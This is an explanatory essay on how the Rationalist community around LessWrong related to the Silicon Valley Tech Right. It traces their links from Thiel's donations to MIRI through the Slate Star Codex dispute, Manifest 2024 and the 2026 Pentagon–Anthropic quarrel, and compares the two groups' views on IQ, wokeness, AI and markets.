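# The Rationalist Community and the Silicon Valley Tech Right in the 2020s

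## Who are the Rationalists and the Tech Right?

The Rationalist community is a movement of people interested in clear reasoning and in the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It formed in the late 2000s around the web forum LessWrong and a few blogs, and many of its members live in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Tech Right is a looser set of technology investors, executives and commentators who support right-wing politics. By 2024 most of them supported Donald Trump. In the early 2020s the two groups shared venues, friends and opponents. In February 2026 the US Defense Department moved to punish the AI company Anthropic for refusing two military uses of its model, Claude, and many Rationalists turned against right-wing technologists who took the government's side. The journalist Max Read, in *What Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon tells us* (2026), described the quarrel as the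 breakup of an alliance. Whether the two groups were ever allied depends partly on who counts as a member of each.

### The Rationalist community

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, began blogging in 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a site he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Over the next three years he wrote about 700 posts, which his readers call the Sequences, on how people reason and how they go wrong. In 2009 he founded LessWrong for people who wanted to discuss them. The forum's *New User's Guide to LessWrong* calls one way of reasoning more rational than another if it more often leads to accurate beliefs and sound choices. In practice, members state beliefs as probabilities, revise them when evidence comes in, bet on them, and applaud people who admit a mistake.

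According to the same guide, Yudkowsky founded the forum partly because he hoped better reasoning would help people think about AI, at a time when few took the subject seriously. He feared that somebody would build a machine far more capable than any human, with aims hostile or indifferent to ours, and that it would wipe out humanity. Opponents call people who expect something like this "doomers".

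The community's other central writer is Scott Alexander, the pen name of a Bay Area psychiatrist who started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and its successor, Astral Codex Ten, in 2021. When Yudkowsky and other leading contributors left LessWrong around 2014, Alexander's blog became the movement's busiest meeting place, and it kept much of that role after a new team relaunched LessWrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, a longtime LessWrong contributor, writes long and frequent round-ups of AI news.

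No single belief defines a Rationalist. Alignment Forum's *Rationalist movement* preserves a 2016 attempt at a definition by Alexander, who describes the community as a tribe. Its members started out a little different from other people, found a flag to rally round, and then developed a culture. They met through LessWrong, and they befriend, date and work with one another. Alexander also considers the more obvious definitions and rejects them. Many people care about being rational but have nothing to do with the community. Many transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome human limits) are not Rationalists, and many Rationalists are not transhumanists. Nearly everyone accepts that Bayesian statistics, the mathematics of updating beliefs on evidence, is useful for something, so that belief does not set Rationalists apart. He jokes that rationalism is "the belief that Eliezer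 Yudkowsky is the rightful caliph". Members use "rationalist-adjacent" for people who accept few or none of the usual positions but like the parties and read the blogs.

This makes the community's politics hard to pin down. Unlike a party, a circle of friends has no platform whose changes anyone can see, only the views of its members, and it is unclear who counts as a member. Sheon Han points out in *Rat Traps* (2024) that Alexander's own reader survey finds more liberals and social democrats than libertarians, although outsiders often assume the community is libertarian.

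### Three neighbours

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. The EA Forum, its main discussion site, describes the Rationalists as a separate community centred on LessWrong and interested in Bayesian reasoning, cognitive bias and risks to human survival. Ozy Brennan, writing as a Rationalist in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, likewise treats effective altruists as a different but closely linked community. The two communities overlap heavily, especially among people who work on AI risk. But a person can belong to either without belonging to the other, for example by giving a tenth of their income to buy malaria nets without having read the Sequences.

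The social scene that calls itself tpot, short for "this part of Twitter", grew partly out of the Rationalist community and partly out of boredom with it. Tara Isabella Burton interviewed several members for *Rational Magic* (2023), published in The New Atlantis. They had come to think that Rationalists and effective altruists cared too much about what they could measure, and had taken up meditation, ritual and tarot. They kept a love of jargon, a refusal to put topics off limits, and a contempt for "wokeness", a mostly critical label for progressive views and norms about race, sex and gender.

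Observers disagree about tpot's politics. The Independent's *The very online ‘gray tribe’ philosophy of alleged UnitedHealthcare killer Luigi Mangione* (2024) calls it right-leaning. Venkatesh Rao, whose blog the scene regards as a precursor, had many friends in it but felt "politically a world away". One of Burton's interviewees described the wider milieu as neither left, right nor centre. Many people in tpot left the Rationalist community or never quite joined it, so a right-wing turn in tpot would be weak evidence of a similar turn among those who stayed.

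Of the groups close to the Rationalists, staff at AI companies matter most to the events of 2026. According to Read, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and most of the company's other executives have long associations with Rationalist and EA circles, though Amodei plays down the EA connection for political reasons. Han recalls that an attentive reader of the Rationalist blogs could almost watch the group that became Anthropic take shape. But Anthropic also has investors, customers and military contracts. Amodei publicly supported Kamala Harris in 2024, and veterans of the Biden administration fill much of the company's policy team, so its politics may differ from those of LessWrong.

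### The Tech Right

The label "Tech Right" seems to date from 2023, when the right-wing commentator Richard Hanania proposed it in *Understanding the Tech Right* for a group that included Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and David Sacks. Hanania's Tech Right combines the right's acceptance of inequality with the left's openness to change. Its members think biology explains much of the difference in how people's lives turn out, favour free markets, and regard wokeness as the ruling dogma of American institutions. Unlike libertarians, they want firm policing and public money for advanced research, and unlike ordinary conservatives, they are relaxed about immigration and keen on reproductive technology. The definition did not require support for Trump, and in 2023 Musk, Sacks and the investor Joe Lonsdale were backing Ron DeSantis, whom Hanania called "the most plausible anti-woke candidate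 who isn't Trump".

A year later, the label had become more or less synonymous with support for Trump's campaign. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, declared for Trump in July 2024. They joined Thiel, Sacks and other investors whom Fortune (2024) described as willing to look past Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election. Andreessen said he worried that an anti-capitalist wing of the Democratic Party would tax startups out of existence. The Tech Right also includes two defense companies. Palantir, which Thiel and Lonsdale co-founded and Alex Karp runs, sells data-analysis software to the military and intelligence agencies. Anduril, which Palmer Luckey co-founded, makes weapons.

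Lonsdale gave an insider's definition of the Tech Right in *The tech right-MAGA alliance is far from over*, which he wrote for The Spectator after Musk and Trump fell out in 2025. He starts with "Technology people who aren't crazy leftists" and then tries to refine it. To him, the real Tech Right is people who want to build physical things, such as reactors, houses and weapons, and who see regulation as the main obstacle. The crypto investor Balaji Srinivasan dislikes the term. In an interview that *Neither left nor right but tech* quotes, he suggests that the same people could soon find themselves "to the internationalist left of the Republicans".

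By any definition, the Tech Right is only a faction of the tech industry. RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025) puts the Democratic share of Silicon Valley's donations since 2000 at 70 to 80 percent. In *Understanding the new Tech Right*, Noah Smith, the economist behind the blog Noahpinion, wrote of the prominent Trump backers in mid-2024 that a list which has to count both Winklevoss twins "is not that impressive". Some of the supposed converts also had earlier ties to the right. Thiel and Luckey were on the right by 2016, and The New York Review of Books notes that Sacks and Andreessen had backed Mitt Romney in 2012. Jordan McGillis (2026), in *How liberals lost tech*, rejects the common liberal account that the Biden administration drove these people away, and dates the break earlier.

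Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022 and wants AI and other technology developed as fast as possible, with little restraint. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as Beff Jezos. The name plays on effective altruism, and the movement defined itself against the doomers. Andreessen added "e/acc" to his social media profile, and Read uses the word "accelerationists" almost interchangeably with the Tech Right. But e/acc is a view about how fast to build technology and the Tech Right is a political camp, so a person can belong to one without the other. Hanania observed in 2023 that some on the Tech Right thought the doomers had a good argument.

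The boundary between the Rationalists and the Tech Right is also unclear. Hanania coined "Tech Right" as a friendlier replacement for "TESCREAL", an acronym that the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres use for a group of Silicon Valley ideologies that includes rationalism and effective altruism. So to those critics, the Rationalists and Thiel belonged to one movement, and Thiel had given money to Yudkowsky's research institute. But few people belong fully to both groups. Yudkowsky, Alexander and Mowshowitz are not on Hanania's or Read's list of the Tech Right.

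### Max Read's thesis

Read published his essay on the evening of 27 February 2026. Hours earlier, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a finding meant for suppliers that could compromise military systems. Read traces the affair to rivalry over government contracts, a political fight between two factions of Silicon Valley capital, and "an almost religious disagreement" about the superintelligence that both sides think they are building. Amodei wants it to arrive first in a liberal democracy, while Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, mainly wants it not to be woke.

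Read writes that Rationalists and the Tech Right had for some time kept up "a kind of factional alliance" in Silicon Valley office politics and in arguments on Twitter and Substack. The alliance rested on a strong belief in IQ, a distaste for wokeness, and, "maybe most importantly", a faith in AI's progress and abilities that liberals and the left did not always share. It shaped the industry's priorities and self-image. It also helped move the industry to the right, a shift Read attributes partly to the rightward movement of centrist Rationalists and their more openly right-wing descendants in scenes like tpot.

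Read calls these centrists the "Grey Tribe", a name Alexander coined in 2014 for people who fit neither the American left nor the right. In a passage Read had quoted in an earlier newsletter, Alexander describes them as libertarian, atheist, fond of blogs and Uber, and angry about the war on drugs.

The allies then split over military AI. Read calls the question of whether the state may force a company to make its model kill "a wedge issue like no other". Rationalists who had tolerated right-wing influencers were suddenly furious with them. Read illustrates the split with an exchange between Alexander, normally a gentle debater, and Katherine Boyle, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz. He argues that if the break lasts, the right will lose the "compliant center" whose assent let it claim to speak for Silicon Valley.

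The thesis combines several claims that could be true or false independently. Two groups can dislike the same things without being allies, or become allies without either changing its position. Read also describes the relationship inconsistently, since people who "tolerated" the Tech Right and gave it their "assent" were doing less than the word alliance implies. In 2024, Han had praised the more discerning Rationalists for not falling for the Winklevoss twins, the anti-democratic blogger Curtis Yarvin or the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, although he thought some had "complicated feelings about Peter Thiel".

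Read's suggestion that Rationalists helped cause the industry's rightward turn is the weakest part of his argument. He cites no voting, donation or survey data to support it. Smith lists seven forces behind the turn, including taxes, antitrust, crypto and resentment of diversity programmes, but not Rationalists. Later in the same essay, Read himself calls the 2018 employee protests, in which Google workers objected to a Pentagon AI project, a direct cause of the right-wing reaction.

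### What "drift" could mean

The claim that Rationalists drifted right could refer to their opinions, their votes or the people they associate with, and each requires different evidence.

The best evidence about opinions comes from asking the same sort of people the same question every year. Alexander's reader survey, which Han calls "the closest thing to a census of the community", nearly does this. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* compares a favourability rating on a five-point scale with the previous year's. However, not all of the blog's readers are Rationalists, and its audience changes. If the average answer moves right, individuals may have changed their minds, or the blog may have lost left-wing readers and gained right-wing ones. Essays in which a known writer reverses a position avoid this problem, but each is evidence about only one person.

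Votes are harder to observe, because ballots are secret and no register lists Rationalists. The available evidence is self-reported voting, public endorsements and donation records. Votes and opinions can also change independently. Someone may back a candidate over a single issue while disagreeing with nearly everything else in the platform, or keep voting Democratic out of habit or dislike of Trump while growing more conservative on crime or race.

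The company people keep is easy to see, because guest lists, funders, podcast appearances and friendly replies on Twitter all leave a record, but it is also the easiest evidence to misread. Rationalists made a principle of arguing politely with people whose views they found abhorrent, and The New Atlantis reports that they tolerated the occasional fascist or neoreactionary (a follower of Yarvin's anti-democratic thought) in the comments for the sake of open debate. These exchanges were never meant to signal agreement, though they may still lead to it. Hanania noticed that technologists who had come to identify with the right played down every disagreement they had with conservatives, and he describes a friend in biotechnology who refused to consider that the right was the greater threat to his own field. A Rationalist who kept the same friends in the industry from 2015 to 2024 could also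 have ended up in a much more right-wing circle without changing any opinions, because some of those friends had moved to the right.

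## How did the two groups come together?

The first link between the two groups was Thiel's funding of Yudkowsky's research institute. In 2000 Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It moved from Atlanta to the Bay Area in February 2005. That December Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered to match up to $100,000 in donations. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the drive succeeded, and Thiel continued to support the institute for many years. His support began before LessWrong existed, and so before there was a Rationalist community to ally with.

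Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* puts Thiel's total donations to the institute at just over $1.6 million, including half of a $400,000 matching fund in 2007. This is the best available figure, though the source, a longevity enthusiasts' site, is not the strongest authority. Thiel also joined the institute's advisory board and took part in two of its Singularity Summits, conferences on the future of AI, in 2006 and 2011.

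Thiel and Yudkowsky may not have wanted the same thing. Yudkowsky had realised by about 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and the institute's stated mission was to create a "Friendly" AI that could improve itself. Thiel's biographies do not mention friendliness. Cato Unbound's *Peter Thiel* describes the institute as promoting the development of artificial intelligence, and a speaker biography from SMU, a university in Dallas, credits Thiel with funding the institute's AI research. Someone could fund the institute as described there without worrying much about extinction. The journalist Keach Hagey (2025) argues that Yudkowsky influenced Thiel's early AI investments, and that Thiel's support inadvertently helped spread apocalyptic ideas about AI. Thiel later attacked AI safety advocates in public.

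By the late 2010s, Open Philanthropy was a more important donor than Thiel. The grantmaker mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and major donor to Democrats. It gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020, according to Timelines Wiki. Thiel's early donations show that he was interested in AI and had long known Yudkowsky's circle, but they cannot explain the Rationalists' politics in the 2020s.

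### Arguments with neoreactionaries

Rationalists encountered neoreaction through online arguments. Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug, wanted to replace democracy with something like a company under a powerful chief executive. Some of his admirers read LessWrong, and one, Michael Anissimov, had become advocacy director of Yudkowsky's institute in 2004. Anissimov later wrote for a neoreactionary blog called More Right, a play on the name LessWrong.

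In early 2013 Alexander wrote a long post that set out the neoreactionary case as persuasively as he could. That October he published "The Anti-Reactionary FAQ", a rebuttal as long as a book chapter, aimed mainly at Yarvin and Anissimov. Neoreactionaries held that life had been getting worse since the age of kings and that monarchies were more stable than democracies. Alexander checked these claims against crime figures and the historical record of revolts and wars of succession. He concluded that the neoreactionaries were wrong on most of their factual claims.

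The exchange can be read as either opposing neoreaction or spreading it. Alexander was one of the movement's most thorough critics, and he quarrelled with Yarvin again in 2025, but he was also one of its main explainers. Journalists cited his essays on what neoreactionaries believed, and some readers must have first met the ideas on his blog, even though he rejected them. If the community had simply ignored Yarvin, it would have had less contact with his ideas and fewer arguments against them.

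Yarvin did not need the Rationalists to reach Thiel. *Silicon Valley's Dark Enlightenment?* (2018), by the British anti-fascist group Hope not Hate, reports that Yarvin was at Thiel's San Francisco mansion around the 2016 election and came away thinking Thiel "enlightened". Thiel had already said in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. His ties to Yudkowsky and Yarvin look like separate relationships of a rich man with wide interests.

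### The Grey Tribe

Alexander's September 2014 essay "I Can Tolerate Anything Except The Outgroup" is about why people hate their neighbours more than distant enemies. He noticed that friends who had scolded anyone for celebrating Osama bin Laden's death were happy to celebrate Margaret Thatcher's. He thought this was because bin Laden was too remote to count as a rival, while Thatcher stood for people they knew and disliked. He argued that Americans belong to a Red Tribe and a Blue Tribe, which differ in religion, food, sport and schooling as well as voting. The tribes mix so little that Alexander could hardly think of a creationist among his friends, though nearly half of Americans were creationists.

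Alexander mentions the Grey Tribe in a parenthesis, as a half-formed attempt to split off a third group. These are the libertarian atheists Read has in mind, and Alexander describes them as eating paleo diets, drinking the meal replacement Soylent and being annoyed that gay rights are still debated. He then drops the subject because, he says, the Greys can count as part of the Blue Tribe for most purposes.

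In 2014 the Greys were a dissenting branch of the liberal side, people who lived among Blues and found them irritating. Near the end of the essay, Alexander notices that he has made the error he describes. He has spent thousands of words attacking the Blue Tribe and enjoyed it, so the Blues must be his own outgroup. A Grey could share that outgroup with a conservative, but Alexander treats the feeling as a bias to watch for and draws no political programme from it.

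### The New York Times dispute

In 2020 the same irritation focused on an article about Slate Star Codex that Cade Metz, a technology reporter at The New York Times, was preparing. Metz had learned Alexander's surname. Alexander objected to its publication because he thought his psychiatric patients should not be able to look up his opinions and because he feared for his safety, but Metz told him that the paper would print it anyway. In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander recalls that the article was originally pitched as a flattering piece about how early he had warned of the coronavirus. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius* that he also understood the article would be positive.

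One Monday evening in June, Alexander deleted the blog and put up a single post accusing the paper of threatening his safety. More than half a million people read it. He gave readers the technology editor's contact details and asked them to be polite. *Slate Star Codex, EA, and self-reflection* quotes the post as also asking any "important tech person" to mention who they were if the technology section might want to keep their goodwill. Alexander was asking influential people in the industry for help, but not for anything political.

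Rationalists organised the response. Ben Pace of the LessWrong team and Rob Bensinger of MIRI helped create a petition that Alexander had requested. The text, reproduced on *DontDoxScottAlexander.com*, asks the paper's editors only to respect his wish to keep his real name out of the article. Paul Graham, who co-founded the startup accelerator Y Combinator, and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed early. Within days more than 6,000 others had signed, including the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism. Most of the well-known signatories were academics and writers, and few were on the right.

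Others saw their own interests at stake. A writer at CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, argued for a formal policy against exposing pseudonymous people, since many important crypto developers are known only by their online handles. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, reported fears that Alexander would be the next person "cancelled". Srinivasan had a larger ambition. In *The Framers and the Framed*, Tanner Greer (2021) counts seven separate questions in the controversy, from whether the newspaper should have printed the name to whether new West Coast institutions should overthrow the old East Coast ones. In Greer's view, Srinivasan had every reason to make opposition to printing the name sound like support for overthrowing the old institutions. Greer himself thought the newspaper had been wrong to name Alexander, but he did not think this was a reason to overthrow them.

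Srinivasan's position was somewhat ironic. The New Republic's *The Tech Baron Seeking to Purge San Francisco of "Blues"* recounts that Metz later reported an email in which Srinivasan had suggested it might be interesting to "sic the Dark Enlightenment audience on a single vulnerable hostile reporter" and to dox that reporter. "Dark Enlightenment" is another name for neoreaction.

Alexander quit his job, revealed his own name and restarted his blog on Substack in January 2021. Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", appeared three weeks later. It presented the blog as a guide to how people in Silicon Valley think, and noted that Sam Altman had praised it, that Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe read it, and that Andreessen and Horowitz followed it on Twitter. It also connected Alexander with Charles Murray's views on race and IQ, and with right-wing figures including Thiel.

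Alexander replied in detail about the personal links. He had met Thiel once, at a party well before Trump's rise, and they had exchanged about two sentences. He had never met the other right-wing figures whom Metz named. One had sent him a sympathetic email about the article. He had written a 30,000-word condemnation of another on his blog, and the two had since corresponded about whether it was fair. He added that he was a Democrat who had voted for Joe Biden in 2020 and, as far as he could remember, for Elizabeth Warren in the primary. Alexander was defending himself, but his claims are specific enough that the people he mentions could contradict them if they were false.

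The article also made the blog look more central to the industry than it was. Alexander's 2020 reader survey drew about 8,000 responses from around the world, about 40 percent of them from people who worked with computers, while the Bay Area alone has several hundred thousand technology workers. Greer thought the blog reached only a handful of tech billionaires and a few dozen academics. Reaching a handful of billionaires still gives a blog a good deal of influence. Elizabeth Spiers, one of the paper's defenders, called that corner of technology small but powerful. The newsletter item *Weekend reading* agreed with much of what the article's critics said but doubted that they had contradicted it.

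Many Rationalists believed the newspaper had tried to punish Alexander for embarrassing it. Greer considered this conspiratorial. He mainly blamed journalists' need to fit a subject into a simple frame, which goes wrong when a reporter is short of time and knows a community only superficially. He thought the newspaper made this problem worse by choosing its broad narratives in advance. He also observed that Rationalists were not hostile to all journalism, since they had largely accepted a critical profile in The New Yorker the year before as fair. But the grievance lasted, and in March 2024 the blogger ZMD (2024) was still putting critical questions to Metz in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. Rationalists and right-wing investors now had an enemy in common, although Alexander wanted one newspaper to leave him alone and Srinivasan wanted to replace the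 press.

### X, Substack and Srinivasan's "Grays"

From 2021 the two groups met mostly on platforms outside the universities and the established press. Andreessen Horowitz was a leading investor in Substack, where Alexander now published his newsletter. The firm profited if his newsletter did well, but it had the same ordinary business connection to every left-wing writer on the site. Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X the next year. Tpot was already active there, and its members could argue with both venture capitalists and AI safety researchers.

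One commenter on the EA Forum, a former Mormon who describes himself as a defender of liberalism, said he came to know Hanania after Hanania praised and shared his essay in favour of surrogacy. Other public figures had either attacked him on the subject or kept quiet. Hanania later had him on his podcast to talk about his sexuality and his argument that the Republican Party was doomed. The commenter found some of Hanania's writing about race and trans people offensive and said so, but he valued the contact because it let him put liberal arguments to a right-leaning audience. Such friendships could form without either person changing his mind, though they would have looked like an alliance to outsiders.

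Srinivasan meanwhile was turning the Greys into something like a political party. He had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz and chief technology officer of the crypto exchange Coinbase. Andreessen wrote an admiring blurb for his 2022 book *The Network State*, which proposes that technologists found their own territories. In a four-hour podcast interview in September 2023, Srinivasan described how "Grays" might take over San Francisco. They would wear grey T-shirts, nod to each other in the street, and carry cards that opened the doors of Gray buildings. They would hold weekly banquets for sympathetic police officers and find technology jobs for the officers' relatives. A parade of 50,000 Grays would march beneath Anduril drones.

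Srinivasan's plan would exclude Blues, the city's liberal voters, from Gray neighbourhoods but welcome Reds, or Republicans. The Nerd Reich's *Cool Gray City of Tech Authoritarians*, a hostile commentary, quotes the interview at length, including his complaint that Blues had "ethnically cleansed" him from the city and his advice to push them out in turn. Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, was then backing a campaign against San Francisco's progressives. He called his politics moderate, but he appeared at Srinivasan's first Network State Conference that October and, according to The New Republic, presented the campaign as part of the same movement.

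Srinivasan used Alexander's three colours but changed the alliances. Alexander had treated the Greys as a kind of Blue, while Srinivasan made them enemies of the Blues and friends of the Reds. He also recommended the sort of tribal loyalty that Alexander's 2014 essay had warned against. According to Benjamin Teitelbaum, writing for the Illiberalism Studies Program, Srinivasan wanted a label outside the two parties because he saw technologists as a "counter-elite" that had grown up in response to failing institutions, including courts, universities and the press. Rationalists had their own complaints about such institutions, but neither those complaints nor using the word "Grey" made someone a supporter of Srinivasan's movement.

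### Manifest 2024

Rationalists' associations became a public issue at Manifest, a festival about prediction markets, where people bet on future events. It was held in June 2024 at Lighthaven, a Berkeley campus that belongs to the organisation behind LessWrong. Austin Chen, who co-organised the festival, listed all 57 featured speakers in *Why so many racists at Manifest?* (2024), which he posted on the EA Forum afterwards. Yudkowsky, Alexander and Hanson were there, along with the forecaster Nate Silver, the journalist Kelsey Piper, several AI safety researchers and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. Hanania also attended. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, debated Brian Chau, who wanted to speed it up.

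The list includes Chris Best, the head of Substack, but not Musk, Thiel, Andreessen, Sacks or Srinivasan. The right-wing guests who caused the trouble were mostly writers and academics interested in genetics and intelligence. Manifest is therefore good evidence that Rationalists mixed with the intellectual right, but much weaker evidence of contact with the investors who backed Trump.

A week later, Jason Wilson and Ali Winston of the Guardian described speakers and guests at the event with links to eugenics and racism, and connected the venue with Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024), by an attendee, called the report "truly lamentable journalism" and compared the weekend to a summer camp crossed with a family reunion. On the EA Forum, a commenter under *Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties* (2024)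 agreed that the Guardian had made basic errors, but was frustrated that Rationalists and effective altruists discussed almost nothing but those errors when nobody had challenged the main allegation about who was there.

An anonymous reviewer who enjoyed parts of the festival found people extremely friendly and wanted to come back. But the reviewer also thought the speakers had attracted a sizeable group who came mainly for controversial subjects, above all eugenics. According to the reviewer, some of them would test each new acquaintance to see how far they could go in discussing race.

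Chen took responsibility for about 40 of the invitations. He had looked for people who were notable, had something interesting to share and would enjoy the event, and he did not endorse all of their views. He found some of Hanania's tweets distasteful but saw more value in Hanania's essays and in their professional dealings. He also argued that betting markets need people who disagree, and that several of these markets attract more right-wing users than left-wing ones. Months earlier, the organisers had worried that too many provocative guests would drive reasonable people away, and had tried to balance them with warm and gracious ones. Chen regretted not doing more of this.

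A professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank replied that he was one of the people they had driven away. He wanted to talk about forecasting, not help balance anybody out. In making his case he misdescribed one of Hanania's essays, and he apologised after other commenters showed the error, but he did not change his mind about attending. The commenters also argued over a tweet in which Hanania had called "these people" animals, which some took to mean Black people. Hanania told one commenter that he had meant criminals and those who excuse them, and that he had written it in anger without thinking. Several people accepted this, but another thought that the racial reading was the natural one and that Hanania could easily have corrected it at the time.

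Moskovitz decided around then to stop funding projects connected with the LessWrong community. The timing suggests that Manifest contributed, and at least one effective altruist who followed his comments on the EA Forum took him to mean that the conference had finally prompted the decision. Another was unsure whether Moskovitz believed that many Rationalists held racist views or just wanted to avoid the trouble of being associated with people said to hold them. Some Rationalists thought the decision was a mistake because they believed that ugly subjects need open discussion. The community had long insisted that talking to people is different from agreeing with them, and acting on that belief now seems to have cost it funding. By mid-2022 Open Philanthropy had given MIRI alone almost $15 million, about nine times what Thiel reportedly gave it.

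## What did they agree on?

People at Manifest could enjoy one another's company without sharing many opinions. But Read claims that a belief in IQ, a distaste for wokeness and a faith in AI united Rationalists and the Tech Right. Both groups also tended to trust markets and people who build things more than regulators, and some members of each later came to worry about falling birth rates. The best way to check these claims about opinions is to compare what the two groups wrote.

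### IQ

Both groups thought that IQ tests measure something real and important, which many people on the left doubted. In *The Parable Of The Talents*, Alexander (2015) assumed most of his readers already knew that IQ is 50 to 80 percent heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for that share of the variation within a population. He added that eminent scientists in some fields have average IQs of around 150 to 160. Since only about one person in 10,000 scores that high, he thought this could hardly be a coincidence. In 2023, Hanania wrote that the Tech Right held a similar view and extended it to other traits, such as work ethic.

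Alexander wrote *The Parable Of The Talents* for readers whom these findings made miserable. One of them, quoted in the essay, asked how to stay sane "in a culture that prizes intelligence above everything else". Alexander thought it was kinder to attribute ability to luck than to effort, since nobody deserves blame for bad luck. He returned to the subject in Slate Star Codex's *Against Individual IQ Worries* (2017), after hearing from people who had scored lower than they expected and concluded they would fail at everything. He defended IQ as one of the best predictors of job performance and income, but said it was much more useful to researchers than to someone wondering about their own future. A test can predict the average income of a thousand people quite well and still be badly wrong about many of them.

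The Tech Right, as Hanania describes it, draws political conclusions from the belief that talent is unequal by nature. Its members reason that affirmative action therefore sacrifices competence, and that reformers are too hopeful about turning criminals into productive citizens.

Hanania also goes further than Alexander's point about heritability. He writes that biology plays a large role in "individual and group outcomes", but high heritability does not by itself support the claim about groups. If a farmer sows the same bag of mixed seed in a rich field and a poor one, genes may explain all the variation in height within each field, while the soil explains why the plants in one field are taller on average. Similarly, IQ could be highly heritable among Americans even if schooling, illness or poverty caused all of an IQ gap between two groups of Americans.

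Rationalists have never agreed about group differences. In one online argument, a participant said that most people who make claims about race and intelligence cannot have the data, so those who sound confident must be confused, racist or both. Another replied that this might be true of most people but not everyone. A third thought it was nicer to assume no difference than to assume one, but that confidence either way was the same kind of mistake. Others found the subject tiresome and pointed out that Rationalists distinguish intelligence from rationality, which clever people often lack.

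Alexander has written about average IQ in different countries. A reader of Astral Codex Ten thought this was a strategic error for someone so worried about AI, because people on the left might start to see AI risk as a right-wing cause and avoid it.

### Wokeness

Rationalists mostly complained about wokeness's effect on argument. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, wrote on the forum that he was "increasingly alarmed by leftist politics in the US" because of how its supporters formed beliefs and imposed the same habits wherever they gained power. He added that things might be just as bad on the right, but that he saw less of it because the left seemed to have taken over the places he could easily observe, such as universities, newspapers and his local government.

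The Tech Right blamed wokeness for much more. Hanania traces many of its members' views to time spent in San Francisco, where they wondered why so many people were homeless and decided that misguided compassion and anti-racism were responsible. Musk also complained about wokeness in AI. In the week of the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, he warned that unless xAI's model Grok won, people would be "ruled by an insufferably woke and sanctimonious AI". A Rationalist could agree completely with Wei Dai's complaint and still vote for Kamala Harris, but someone who shared Musk's complaint would find it much harder to vote for her.

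The pandemic made the two complaints look more alike. According to Hanania, Silicon Valley was worried about the coronavirus while much of the liberal establishment was calling the worry racist. Rationalists also worried early, and over the next year and a half they criticised the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention more than perhaps any other organisation. But they also mocked opponents of vaccination. Rationalists wanted the experts to reason better, and most of them kept reading what the experts wrote.

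Much of the Tech Right did not, according to Hanania's *Why the Tech Right Failed*, published in 2026 after he turned against his former allies. Hanania had belonged to some of their group chats, and he writes that many members suspected something was wrong with the 2020 election and with the scientific consensus on mRNA vaccines, and were hard to talk out of it. In his account, they had decided that journalists and experts could not be trusted, and turned to anonymous social media accounts that were far less accurate. Hanania may be biased against the group now, and outsiders cannot check the private chats. But he also cites Andreessen's public statement that he gets his information from old books, podcasts, AI models and X.

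Hanania still thinks left-wing ideas about race and sexuality were misguided, but he no longer hopes that clever outsiders will make the right more sensible, because he now thinks intelligence does little to protect people from false beliefs. Rationalists had been warning since the Sequences that clever people are good at fooling themselves.

### Powerful AI

Both groups took the idea of superhuman machines seriously when many critics on the left dismissed it as hype. One of those critics, Molly White, complains in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that effective altruists and effective accelerationists both treat enormously powerful AI as imminent. She thinks this distracts from the harm AI is already doing, for example through biased algorithms, and that the distraction benefits companies that stand to profit.

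However, they disagreed about what such a machine would do. Yudkowsky's fear of extinction led him to call for an international ban. Andreessen has written that AI "will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it". He considers developing it a moral obligation and regards people who hold it back as little better than murderers. Each objects more strongly to the other's policy because he expects AI to be so powerful.

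The two groups may not agree on how powerful AI will be. In an interview for Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Ozy Brennan said that Andreessen expects AI to transform the world as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to turn the asteroid belt into a giant solar-powered habitat for immortals. "That seems like an important disagreement to me," Brennan added. The internet comparison probably understates Andreessen's hopes, which include curing all diseases and travelling to other stars. But Brennan is right that someone can be very enthusiastic about AI products without believing in anything like Yudkowsky's superintelligence.

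Musk is closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen on the danger of AI. He has compared building AI to "summoning the demon", but he still founded an AI company. So members of the Tech Right did not fully agree on the belief that Read thinks did most to unite them with the Rationalists.

### Markets and builders

According to the encyclopedia article *Rationalist community*, Rationalists and Silicon Valley's founders were both optimistic that intelligent capitalists and technocrats could make everyone richer. Rationalists who had watched health officials blunder through the pandemic were also ready to believe that other regulators did more harm than good.

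But Alexander trusted competition less than Andreessen does. His 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" includes a story about competing fish farms whose waste pollutes the lake they share. They would all earn more if every farm paid for a filter. But any single farm can save money by switching its filter off while the others leave theirs on, so one after another they switch them off, and everyone ends up poorer. Alexander thought many of the world's problems had this form, and that solving them usually took somebody with the power to make everyone cooperate.

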